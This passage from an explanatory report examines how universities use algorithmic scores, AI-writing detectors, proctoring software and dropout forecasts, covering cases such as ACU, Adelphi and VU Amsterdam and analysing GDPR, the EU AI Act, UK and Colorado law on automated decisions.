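The models' bands differed for 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about one and a half bands. If the university had automatically refused everyone below band 8, many people's chances would have depended on whether the developers had included one more year of old data.

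The researchers wanted to know whether the luck of the draw also affected human decisions. They defined "algorithmic sensitivity" as

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

Here Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, H is the higher of the two scores, and L is the lower. E is the average over all applicants on whom the models disagreed. Nobody can observe the same applicant's result under both scores, but the officers saw one of the two at random, so the researchers could compare groups of similar applicants.

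| | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.3 |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.6 |
| Both groups | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 |

If scores had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in five. The result was broadly similar for applicants whom at least one model had placed in band 9 or 10, and who therefore had a more realistic chance of admission. Their admission rate was roughly 9%, and the difference was about half a percentage point.

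The effect did not grow as the gap between the scores widened, which should also have happened if officers simply followed the score. (The paper's breakdown reverses the signs for applicants whom the first model rated higher, but correcting them does not produce a clear pattern.) Officers admitted more of the applicants for whom they saw the higher score when the scores were three bands apart, but fewer when the scores were five bands apart.

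This is good evidence that the officers did not just copy the score. Because the researchers looked at final admissions, their result also includes any advantage an applicant might have gained from an earlier or closer reading. But the experiment can rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. An effect that small could still matter to applicants, because raising a 4% chance of admission to 5% improves it by a quarter.

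The study does not show that the officers were correcting the models' mistakes. They may have ignored the scores, or taken them seriously while allowing for a band or two of error, and Lee and colleagues cannot tell which. Every group of officers had scores, so the experiment also cannot show what difference having them made. The Pennsylvania parole study compared decisions made with and without forecasts, and there the forecasts changed which prisoners the board released.

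I would not expect the result to carry over automatically to Syracuse.

An experienced officer who has the whole application open can easily disregard a score from 1 to 10. A summary is harder to disregard, because it supplies some of the facts the officer would use to disagree with it. GRADE's scores also had a different role, since a low score cut the time spent reading an application from 20 minutes to four.

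### Automatic offers and automatic refusals

Edith Cowan University in Western Australia openly wants to take people out of some decisions. The university handles about 70,000 applications a year, according to iTnews, including applications for research degrees and for credit towards a course. Its system checks the application form, uploaded documents and the university's own records against the published entry requirements. It then recommends an outcome and shows how the evidence relates to each requirement. Uncertain or complicated cases go to an experienced assessor.

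At present a person can review the recommendation and the reasons for it before finalising the outcome. Peter Corbett, the director of student administration, said the university was now "reasonably confident" that it did not need a person every time. He would like the system to make automatic offers, though the university has given no date. Some cases would still go to assessors.

Checking whether somebody has completed the required maths course differs from judging an essay because there is usually a correct answer, and an assessor who sees the evidence can tell if the system got it wrong. Under the new plan, though, the system would also determine which cases were uncertain, so an assessor would never see an offer that it made confidently but wrongly.

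Most applicants would probably mind that less than a wrong refusal, because an automatic offer gives them what they asked for and they can still turn it down. If people handle every case where the system makes no offer, nobody gets a refusal from a computer alone. A mistaken offer can still harm a student who, for instance, moves abroad and pays fees for a course they have little chance of passing. The university also has a financial reason to be generous with offers, since its revenue is closely tied to admissions.

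Many American colleges make offers without waiting for a full application. KJZZ's *With students scarce, college admissions offices get friendlier, less intimidating* (2026) reports that public universities in 17 states admit school pupils who have not applied. More than 150 private colleges make direct offers to students who fill out the Common App, a shared application form. These schemes are meant to attract students, and a pupil who gets no offer this way can normally still apply.

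The objection is that not making an offer is also a decision. Suppose a course has 100 places and 300 applicants. The system makes 80 offers on the first day, and all 80 applicants accept. Assessors then carefully read the other 220 applications, but only 20 places are left, so those applicants have on average a 9% chance. A person makes every refusal, but the system has already filled most of the places. Assessors can't take back an offer if they find somebody better than the weakest of the first 80.

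This objection is much weaker where there is room for everyone who qualifies. KJZZ reports that public colleges in the US accept nearly eight in ten applicants, and private ones about seven in ten. At many of these colleges, an automatic offer to one person probably doesn't take a place from anyone else. People who have to wait may still miss a scholarship or accept a place elsewhere. A pupil who hears that classmates have received offers may also conclude that there is no point in applying, and if she doesn't apply, she has no decision to challenge.

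Selective universities, by contrast, would save little time by automating only their offers. The university in the experiment accepted only about 1,060 of its 19,545 applicants, so even if it automated every offer, its staff would still have to read more than 18,000 applications. To save much time, it would have to spend less time on the applicants it rejects. GRADE did this in 2013, when it singled out 27 likely admissions and 413 likely rejections for a quick check. A promise to automate only offers is therefore easier to keep at universities that accept most applicants, though applicants have more reason to want it at selective ones.

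Assessors who handle the doubtful cases may expect to find something wrong with them if they know that the system has already approved the straightforward applicants. To counter this, the university could mix in some applications that the system would have approved, without marking them. If assessors rejected many of those too, the university would learn that its staff and its system were applying different standards, and could find out which was wrong before sending more offers.

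## Automated tools that put a student's place at risk

Few universities, if any, let software decide whether a student loses their place, but software often starts the process or supplies the main evidence. A detector may indicate that a chatbot wrote an essay, exam software may fail to detect a student's face on the webcam, or a model may forecast that a student will drop out. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the student can see that result and respond to it.

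### How a detector arrives at a percentage

A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its prose tends to be predictable. Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checks, sells a detector that looks for this predictability. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, the company trained the detector on AI-generated text and about two decades of student writing. Teachers see the percentage of the text that the tool attributes to AI.

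A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the tool is certain, although a teacher could easily read it that way. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, lists several things that a result such as "98% AI-generated" might mean. A high score also doesn't show that a student broke the rules, because the student may have disclosed using AI, as UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out.

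Some people also rely on common words and set phrases, especially in a second language, which makes their writing predictable. *Who Wrote This?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61.3% of the essays to AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%.

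Those were early detectors, and newer tests give very mixed results. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared several detectors on academic texts written before ChatGPT. Some wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the texts, and others flagged nearly all of them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, but many more when a "mixed" label also counted as a flag. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that most detectors struggle with text that a person and an AI wrote together, and that accuracy drops sharply for short answers.

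### Small error rates in a large university

In 2023, Turnitin tested its detector on 800,000 papers from before 2019, which it assumed were human work. The detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of them. In a separate test, it caught 84.2% of AI-written documents. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical university whose students submit 100,000 essays a year, using three guesses about how many of those essays a chatbot wrote.

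| Essays written by AI | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,420 | 630 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 1,684 | 686 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 842 | 693 | 45% |

The top row may be closest to the truth. UTS, a university in Sydney, reports Turnitin's finding that 10% of Australian submissions were more than 80% AI-written, though that figure comes from the company's own detector. Most of the essays in all three rows are written honestly, so the number of wrongful flags hardly changes, but a flag is much weaker evidence of cheating where cheating is rare.

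A student who writes 24 honest essays over a three-year degree would have about a 16% chance of being flagged at least once, if every essay carried the same independent risk. But the risk probably depends on the student's style, so most students will never be flagged and a few will be flagged repeatedly. An official may see a second flag as a sign of habitual cheating when it only reflects the same writing style.

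Better detectors would reduce wrongful flags. Pangram gives its latest model a false-positive rate of about one in 24,000, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*. At that rate, the 630 wrongful flags would fall to about four. But the figure is Pangram's own, and the company still advises teachers not to treat a high score as proof.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that no amount of engineering can remove the problem entirely. Let *d* measure how far one student's writing differs from AI's, from 0 if the two are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. For any detector that judges only the finished text:

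false-positive rate ≥ detection rate − d

If *d* is 0.8, a detector that catches 84% of AI text must wrongly flag at least 4% of that student's honest essays. If *d* is above 0.84, the formula sets no minimum. Somebody would have to measure how many students write enough like a chatbot for the minimum to apply, but there are probably few, since the best detectors have low error rates. A better detector cannot protect those students, so somebody has to look at other evidence, such as notes and drafts.

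### Accusations at Australian Catholic University

At Australian Catholic University (ACU), students often had to supply that evidence after the university accused them. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports from internal documents that ACU registered nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any that relied on Turnitin's detector alone.

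A quarter is far more than the 7% of wrong flags in the table's top row, but a university may also drop a case it can't prove. The claim about immediate dismissal is harder to accept. Emails and documents that ABC News obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. A paramedic student, whose essay had scored 84%, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. He gave the university dozens of pages to show that he had not used AI. Officials had also asked students for their internet search histories, a practice ACU says it has ended.

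Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. Meanwhile her transcript was marked "results withheld", and she believes this is partly why she did not get a graduate job. People made the final decision in her case and got it right, but by then she had already been harmed by the accusation. In a letter to another student, the university blamed delays on the volume of referrals and a lack of staff. A detector can produce accusations much faster than people can investigate them. ACU stopped using its detector in March 2025, after knowing about the tool's problems for more than a year.

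The University of Melbourne has a better rule, which bars staff from accusing a student because of a high score alone. They must first find other evidence, such as invented references or a marked difference from the student's earlier work. But the students' union told Farrago, the student magazine, that staff allegedly based many accusations in 2023 solely on the score. The union says training and reforms in 2025 have improved matters. Students still cannot see Turnitin's report in the system, so they depend on staff to disclose it.

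### Adelphi University and the right to a real decision

Orion Newby, who is autistic, was in his first semester at Adelphi University in New York State when a professor gave his history essay a zero. Turnitin's detector had scored it as 100% AI-generated. According to Newsday, the professor also thought the essay did not sound like Newby or any other college student. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, both of which classed the essay as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer recorded a violation, ordered him to attend a workshop on plagiarism and rejected his appeal. The penalty was mild, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, a serious risk for a student whose ordinary writing style may set off the detector again.

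Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. The judge did not rule on whether the detector was accurate. He based his decision partly on an email in which the professor urged Newby to object and said he had expected the integrity office to make up its own mind. But the office had notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The professor and the office each seem to have relied on the other, so it is unclear whether anybody had properly weighed the evidence when the university recorded the violation.

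The university had also denied Newby the adviser guaranteed under its own code, ignored two conflicting results from other detectors, and let the same officer decide both the case and the appeal. Those two results were weak evidence, since detector results vary so much that a worried family can probably find a tool that gives the result it wants. Still, someone should have followed them up by asking why one tool gave the essay 100% and another 0%.

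Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. Some students succeed without going to court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work. Enrolled students in England and Wales can also complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an option most refused applicants lack.

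The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university. Students should receive all the relevant evidence, including detector reports, and have a chance to explain how they produced their work. The people deciding the case should understand the software's limits, consider whether they themselves are biased against the writing style of a student who is disabled or not a native speaker, and give reasons for their decision.

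Universities have failed to do this even when people examined the work closely. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with earlier work but did not share all of that work with the student. The detector had previously flagged another of the student's essays, which the university had accepted as genuine. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. In another case, an international student said in an oral examination that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The OIA found that the university had misrepresented this as an admission of using AI. The OIA also upheld a complaint from a third student, who had argued that the oral examination took place too long after the essay for them to remember it well.

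Ali, in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, describes a law student whose university dismissed him over his thesis. He argued that AI detectors were unreliable, but on 29 October 2026 Dubai's highest court upheld the dismissal because there was other evidence. A court-appointed expert had found that the thesis cited judgments that did not exist. Anyone can check whether a judgment exists, and a law student who cites an invented one has done something wrong whether or not AI invented it.

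### The webcam check at VU Amsterdam

Exam software can harm a student before anybody reviews its output. Proctorio, which makes software for supervising exams remotely, says its system flags suspicious behaviour for exam staff to judge. But when Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam used it during the pandemic, students also had to pass an automatic webcam check before they could see the questions. Robin Pocornie, a black master's student, received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". Several times the software shut her out during an exam, and no later review could give her back the time she spent logging in again.

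The university denied that her skin colour was the cause, so she complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Institute's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) announced an interim decision. Because she could not examine the software herself, the Institute let her rely on general research showing that face detection works less well on darker skin. That research was enough for a presumption of discrimination when combined with the trouble she had had, which nobody disputed. The university then had ten weeks to prove otherwise. It had cited a study commissioned by the supplier, but outsiders could not read it, and the university's own data did not compare her properly with other students.

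In October 2023 the Institute decided that the software had not discriminated against her. According to *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* in the university's independent newspaper, Ad Valvas, VU had shown that her problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) reports that the Institute did not rule out that such software discriminates in other situations.

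The Institute did find racial discrimination in how people had handled her complaint, which the university left unaddressed for seven months. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) apologised but described the handling as a lack of sufficient care. Proctorio's *Our commitment to our principles* cited the handling of the complaint as the company's reason for ending its contract with the university.

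The interim decision may be more useful to other students than the final one, because it required the university to produce evidence that Pocornie could not get herself. A student should not lose exam time because of her glasses. A hearing months later cannot restore that time, so she would need someone on duty during the exam who could override the check and let her in.

### Forecasting who will drop out

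A forecast that a student will drop out is harder to contest, because there is no past event to investigate. Developers make these forecasts by fitting a formula to the records of former students, much as they build a prisoner's risk score. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 89% of nearly 1,000 colleges and universities had invested in predictive analytics of some kind. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Brookings, 2025) notes that universities use such predictions to target support.

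Gándara and colleagues built their own models to look for racial bias, using a national American study of people who were in tenth grade, at about 15 or 16, in 2002. The data included 27 facts about each of 15,244 people, such as school grades, family background and race. The models predicted whether those who attended a four-year college would have a degree eight years after they were due to finish school. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the records, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits. The predictions were right 77% of the time, only modestly better than assuming that everybody would graduate, since roughly 70% did.

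The table applies the published error rates of one model to 1,000 students from each group.

| Group | Graduated, but model predicted failure | Did not graduate, and model predicted failure | Did not graduate, but model predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 44 | 73 | 199 |
| Black | 106 | 296 | 146 |
| Hispanic | 133 | 264 | 103 |
| White | 86 | 99 | 184 |

Among students who graduated, the model wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic and 19% of black students, compared with 12% of white and 6% of Asian students. Among those who did not graduate, it wrongly predicted success more often for white and Asian students. Among students predicted to fail, however, the model was wrong about roughly 47% of white students but only 26% of black students, because a larger share of the black students did not graduate. Gándara and colleagues tried four techniques for reducing the bias.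 Some narrowed the gaps, but none removed them all.

The harm from each error depends on how the university uses the forecast. If it offers tutoring, the 106 black students who would have graduated anyway lose little, though staff may come to see them as likely failures. The worse error in that case is offering nothing to the 184 white students who needed help. If the university instead presses students to leave, the 106 black students may lose degrees they would have earned.

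An adviser who sees a poor forecast for a student may try to help by suggesting an easier subject, but the suggestion can become pressure. Gándara and colleagues report concerns that such advice could steer minority students away from demanding courses. The student gets no hearing, because nobody has accused her of anything, and she may never learn that a forecast prompted the advice.

If a university wanted to remove her because of the forecast, it would at least have to show her the forecast and the facts behind it. She could correct a mistake in her record or explain that she had recovered from an illness, and somebody would need the power to set the forecast aside. But she cannot prove that she will pass exams she has not yet taken, whereas a student accused of cheating can produce notes and drafts. If she leaves, the records will show that she did not graduate, and a model trained on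 those records would then treat the forecast as correct.

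## What European, British and American law requires

Where a student studies mostly determines whether her university must show her the forecast behind its advice and let someone overrule it. The European Union generally bans solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. The United Kingdom had the same ban until February 2026, when it replaced most of the ban with a right to challenge such decisions afterwards. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so students' and prisoners' rights there depend on state law.

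### The European ban, element by element

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

The processing has to be automated, but it need not involve AI. A weighted sum counts, and so does the sorting program behind France's old admissions platform. Article 22 also mentions profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, as a reoffending score does. A university that let a computer draw lots for its places would not be profiling applicants, but it would still be automating a decision.

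To count, a decision must have either a legal effect, which changes a person's rights or status, or a similarly significant effect. European guidelines give university admission as an example of the second kind. The law's wording does not exclude favourable decisions, so an automatic offer may count as well as an automatic refusal.

The hardest word to interpret in the ban is "solely". If any human involvement were enough, a university could avoid the ban by having somebody click "approve". In 2019, when the same rules applied in Britain, the UK regulator, the ICO, summarised the European guidance on what human reviewers must do. They should not "routinely" apply the computer's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they must weigh it together with other factors.

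An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Universities would struggle to rely on the first two grounds. A university whose staff read every application last year would find it hard to show that automation is necessary, though one with 50,000 applications might argue that it is. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who must accept automation or give up the course has little choice. A public university is therefore likely to need a specific law authorising automated decisions.

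Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The reviewer must have the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", according to European guidance that the ICO quotes. The reviewer should also consider any new information the person provides. But this review happens only when somebody asks, so if a computer refuses 1,000 applicants and 40 object, a human has to look at only 40 applications.

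Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as ethnic origin and health. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards.

### When the score is already the decision

Often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave a lender a poor score for a person known in court papers as OQ, and the lender refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

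The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither organisation would have been answerable under Article 22, because SCHUFA would have said it made no decision and the lender could not have explained a formula it had never seen.

The judgment matters for advisory scores because the court considered how a score is used after the computer produces it. However, the judgment does not define "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so it is unclear whether the judgment covers scores that lead to refusal less often.

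Staff in Catalonia almost never change RisCanvi's risk levels, but this alone does not show that decisions on release draw strongly on them. The SCHUFA test looks at how strongly a decision draws on the score, so a good score that careful people nearly always follow might meet it as easily as a bad score that nobody checks.

### The explanation a person can demand

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained this requirement in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

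The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data were used to produce the result and how, in a form that an ordinary person can understand. One acceptable method is to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A complicated formula or a list of every step in the calculation is not enough.

The invented risk formula from the start of this report shows how that could work. A man of 35 with six previous convictions had a 38% risk and a "medium" rating. With four convictions, his risk would have been about 27% and his rating "low". Told this, he would know that if two of the six convictions belong to somebody else with the same name, correcting the mistake would change his rating. Glenn Rodriguez could not find out how a correction would change his COMPAS score, because the formula was secret.

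Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The New York judge who read the COMPAS records left any such exception for parole to the legislature.

### Prisons come under a different law

The GDPR does not apply when public authorities carry out criminal penalties. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead, and each EU country implements it through its own legislation. Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Such decisions are allowed only if EU or national law authorises them and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A prisoner's consent is not enough, which is sensible because few prisoners would feel free to refuse.

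A European country could therefore pass an eligibility rule like Louisiana's, under which a moderate score rules out parole, but it would have to let a person intervene for the prisoner. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin.

In other respects, the directive gives prisoners weaker rights than the GDPR gives people who apply for loans. The directive's right of access does not include the logic behind an automated decision, so a prisoner cannot simply rely on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which concerned the GDPR. The directive's preamble does mention an explanation among the suitable safeguards. The SCHUFA judgment also concerned the GDPR, but Article 11 of the directive uses very similar wording, and a court would probably take the judgment into account.

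Where a judge decides on release, as in Catalonia, data protection regulators may inspect the prison service but have no power over the judge's decision. A prisoner who thinks the judge just followed the score has to appeal.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation in October 2024. Under the recommendation, AI should assist staff without replacing them, and decisions that affect people's rights should be open to human review. It isn't binding, but a prisoner's lawyer can cite it in member states, including the UK.

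### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies even if a human makes the final decision. It places the strictest duties short of a ban on uses that it classes as "high-risk". Several of these are relevant to prisons and universities:

- deciding who gets into a school, college or university
- assessing what students have learned
- assessing what level of education somebody should receive or can get access to
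- watching for cheating during tests
- assessing the risk that somebody will offend or reoffend, if an authority that enforces criminal law uses the system and the assessment does not rest solely on profiling
- helping a court to interpret facts and apply the law to them.

Prison services count as enforcing criminal law because they carry out penalties. Exam software such as Proctorio clearly fits the list. Software that checks essays for AI-written text may not, because an essay written at home is not obviously a test. The list does not name dropout forecasts either, though a forecast that decides who may take a course might qualify. European Commission guidelines may settle some of these cases, but they were still in draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* after the act's revision in July 2026.

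Systems that do only narrow or preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk category, unless they profile people. Software that converts marks from different schools to a common scale might qualify for this exception, but software that adds a comment on how ambitious the applicant seems probably would not.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for all eight listed areas, including education, law enforcement and the courts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, names education specifically. A later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, and does not affect parole or admissions.

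Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A prison service could therefore keep using an old risk tool for almost four more years before it had to meet the act's main duties.

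Some tools may not count as AI under the act, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Experts chose the weights for three of RisCanvi's five risks, so a prisoner in Catalonia might conceivably get the act's protection for some of his scores but not others. This problem doesn't arise under the GDPR or the directive for prisons, because neither depends on a definition of AI.

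Once the duties apply, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it properly. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The act does not list time separately, though it is what parole boards and admissions offices most often lack. A lawyer could argue that somebody with two minutes per case does not have the necessary support.

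The act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right goes further than the GDPR because it covers advisory scores, and it would help prisoners most, since the directive that applies to them gives them little. The right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so someone could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the system counting as high-risk, and it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

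### Whether the ban on crime prediction reaches parole

Since February 2025, the act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. Read literally, the ban could cover some parole scores, because they predict crime and a program that calculates one from a person's record is profiling that person.

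There are good reasons to read it more narrowly. In the preamble, lawmakers object to judging people by things like their nationality, debts or type of car without a reasonable suspicion, based on verifiable facts, that they have done anything. A prisoner's convictions are verifiable facts about what he did. The list of high-risk uses also includes reoffending tools that do not rest solely on profiling, so lawmakers must have expected some to remain legal.

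But the ban's explicit exception doesn't fit parole well either. It covers AI that helps people assess whether somebody was involved in a crime, and a parole panel already knows that and needs to predict what the prisoner will do next.

The safest reading is that a score is lawful if staff combine it with interviews, reports and the prisoner's conduct to reach their own assessment of risk. A rule that refused parole solely because of a score calculated from the prisoner's record would be much more likely to break the ban. The courts would still have to decide whether an assessment that uses past convictions is more than profiling.

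### Britain's change from a ban to a right of challenge

After Brexit, the UK kept its own copy of the GDPR, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to decisions made before then.

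In the UK, an organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law before it lets a computer decide, but it needs one of a few special justifications if the decision uses sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

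The safeguards look much like the old ones. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old law required a university to justify automating a refusal before it did so. The main difference for an applicant is that the university can now usually go ahead, and the applicant has to object.

The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can specify what counts as meaningful through regulations, which Parliament must approve. In theory, those regulations could allow a brief look at a score to count.

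For now, the best guide is a draft that the regulator published in March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

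A human has to be involved in each person's case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because anyone whose case is not checked has had a solely automated decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. Under this draft guidance, Ofqual could hardly have relied on teachers' rankings to show that humans had decided the grades of large classes in 2020. The draft also mentions awarding grades as a decision that may be significant.

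It also contains a possible loophole. In the regulator's view, a computer that applies a simple rule set by a person is not making a decision. A university that requires an A in maths could have a computer reject everybody without one, since the university made that choice itself. Rejecting an applicant for a low predicted score is different because the computer has evaluated her. A committee that gives French 50% and history 30% and lets a spreadsheet do the rest of the work, as many in France do, falls between these two cases. The committee set the rule, but the total is also an evaluation of the applicant.

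The ordinary test, which applies to universities and prisons, is meant to be more demanding than the one for the British intelligence services. A decision by the intelligence services is entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so it would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never did. For universities and prisons, having the opportunity to step in is not enough.

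The draft is part of a set of documents that the regulator published for consultation. It will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still called that code "forthcoming" in November 2026.

### British prisoners' version of the right

The 2025 act made similar changes to the rules for authorities that enforce criminal law, which should cover the prison service and the Parole Board. These rules apply only to decisions with an adverse effect, so they would not apply if a computer approved somebody's release. A solely automated decision may use sensitive data, such as health records, only if the prisoner explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises the decision.

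Prisoners have the same safeguards as students, but an authority can withhold them for several reasons, including to protect public security and to avoid undermining the enforcement of criminal penalties. A prison service could plausibly argue that a prisoner who learned how his score worked would try to manipulate it.

If the authority withholds the safeguards, it must reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Oddly, this means that a prisoner who is told nothing gets a human review automatically, while one who has the normal safeguards must ask for it. This may help a prisoner who would never have thought to ask. But the reviewer will know only what is in the file, and the prisoner has no chance to point out what it omits, such as that he has stopped drinking.

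The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the committee called the existing law "patchy and confused". It had heard about harms including the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect black and minority ethnic people.

### Colorado's new law for students

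In 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad American laws on AI. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The replacement covers decisions about access to education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services, and does not mention parole.

From 1 January 2027, an organisation must tell people if it uses automated technology that materially influences such a decision. After an unfavourable decision it has 30 days to explain, in plain language, what part the technology played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

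Colorado's definition of human review is the clearest of any discussed here. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it, and must consider the available primary evidence. For a university applicant, that would presumably mean reading her application and not just a summary of it. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". This requirement describes automation bias well but is hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the computer after careful thought leaves the same record as one who agrees without thinking.

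Several limits make the right weaker than this definition suggests. The organisation has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Tools that summarise information for a human reader are exempt if they do not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This exemption may suit universities that use AI as Syracuse does. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and usually has to give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, criticises the ban on private lawsuits and the many exemptions in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

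The law does not expressly exempt public or nonprofit universities. It applies to any "person doing business in Colorado", which leaves some room to argue that a state university is not covered. But it also refers to school districts' complaint procedures, so lawmakers evidently expected it to cover public education.

Universities subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, have an easier way to comply. They can use their existing procedures for inspecting and correcting records, provided that these also allow for reconsideration where the law requires it. FERPA protects people who attend or have attended the university, so its procedures may not help applicants who never got in. The attorney general must issue rules by 1 January 2027, and these could close this gap.

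A refused applicant cannot yet use the new law in December 2026, because it takes effect in January 2027. It is unclear whether the 2024 law it replaces protects her until then, since that law was due to start on 30 June 2026. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### California's inventory of high-risk systems

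California has privacy regulations on automated decisions about education, but they apply only to businesses of a certain size or type. They therefore don't cover public and nonprofit universities, which include nearly all of the state's best-known institutions. From 1 January 2027, businesses that already automate such decisions must give notice, explain on request how the technology was used and, with exceptions, let people opt out. A business may refuse an opt-out, for example, if people can appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision.

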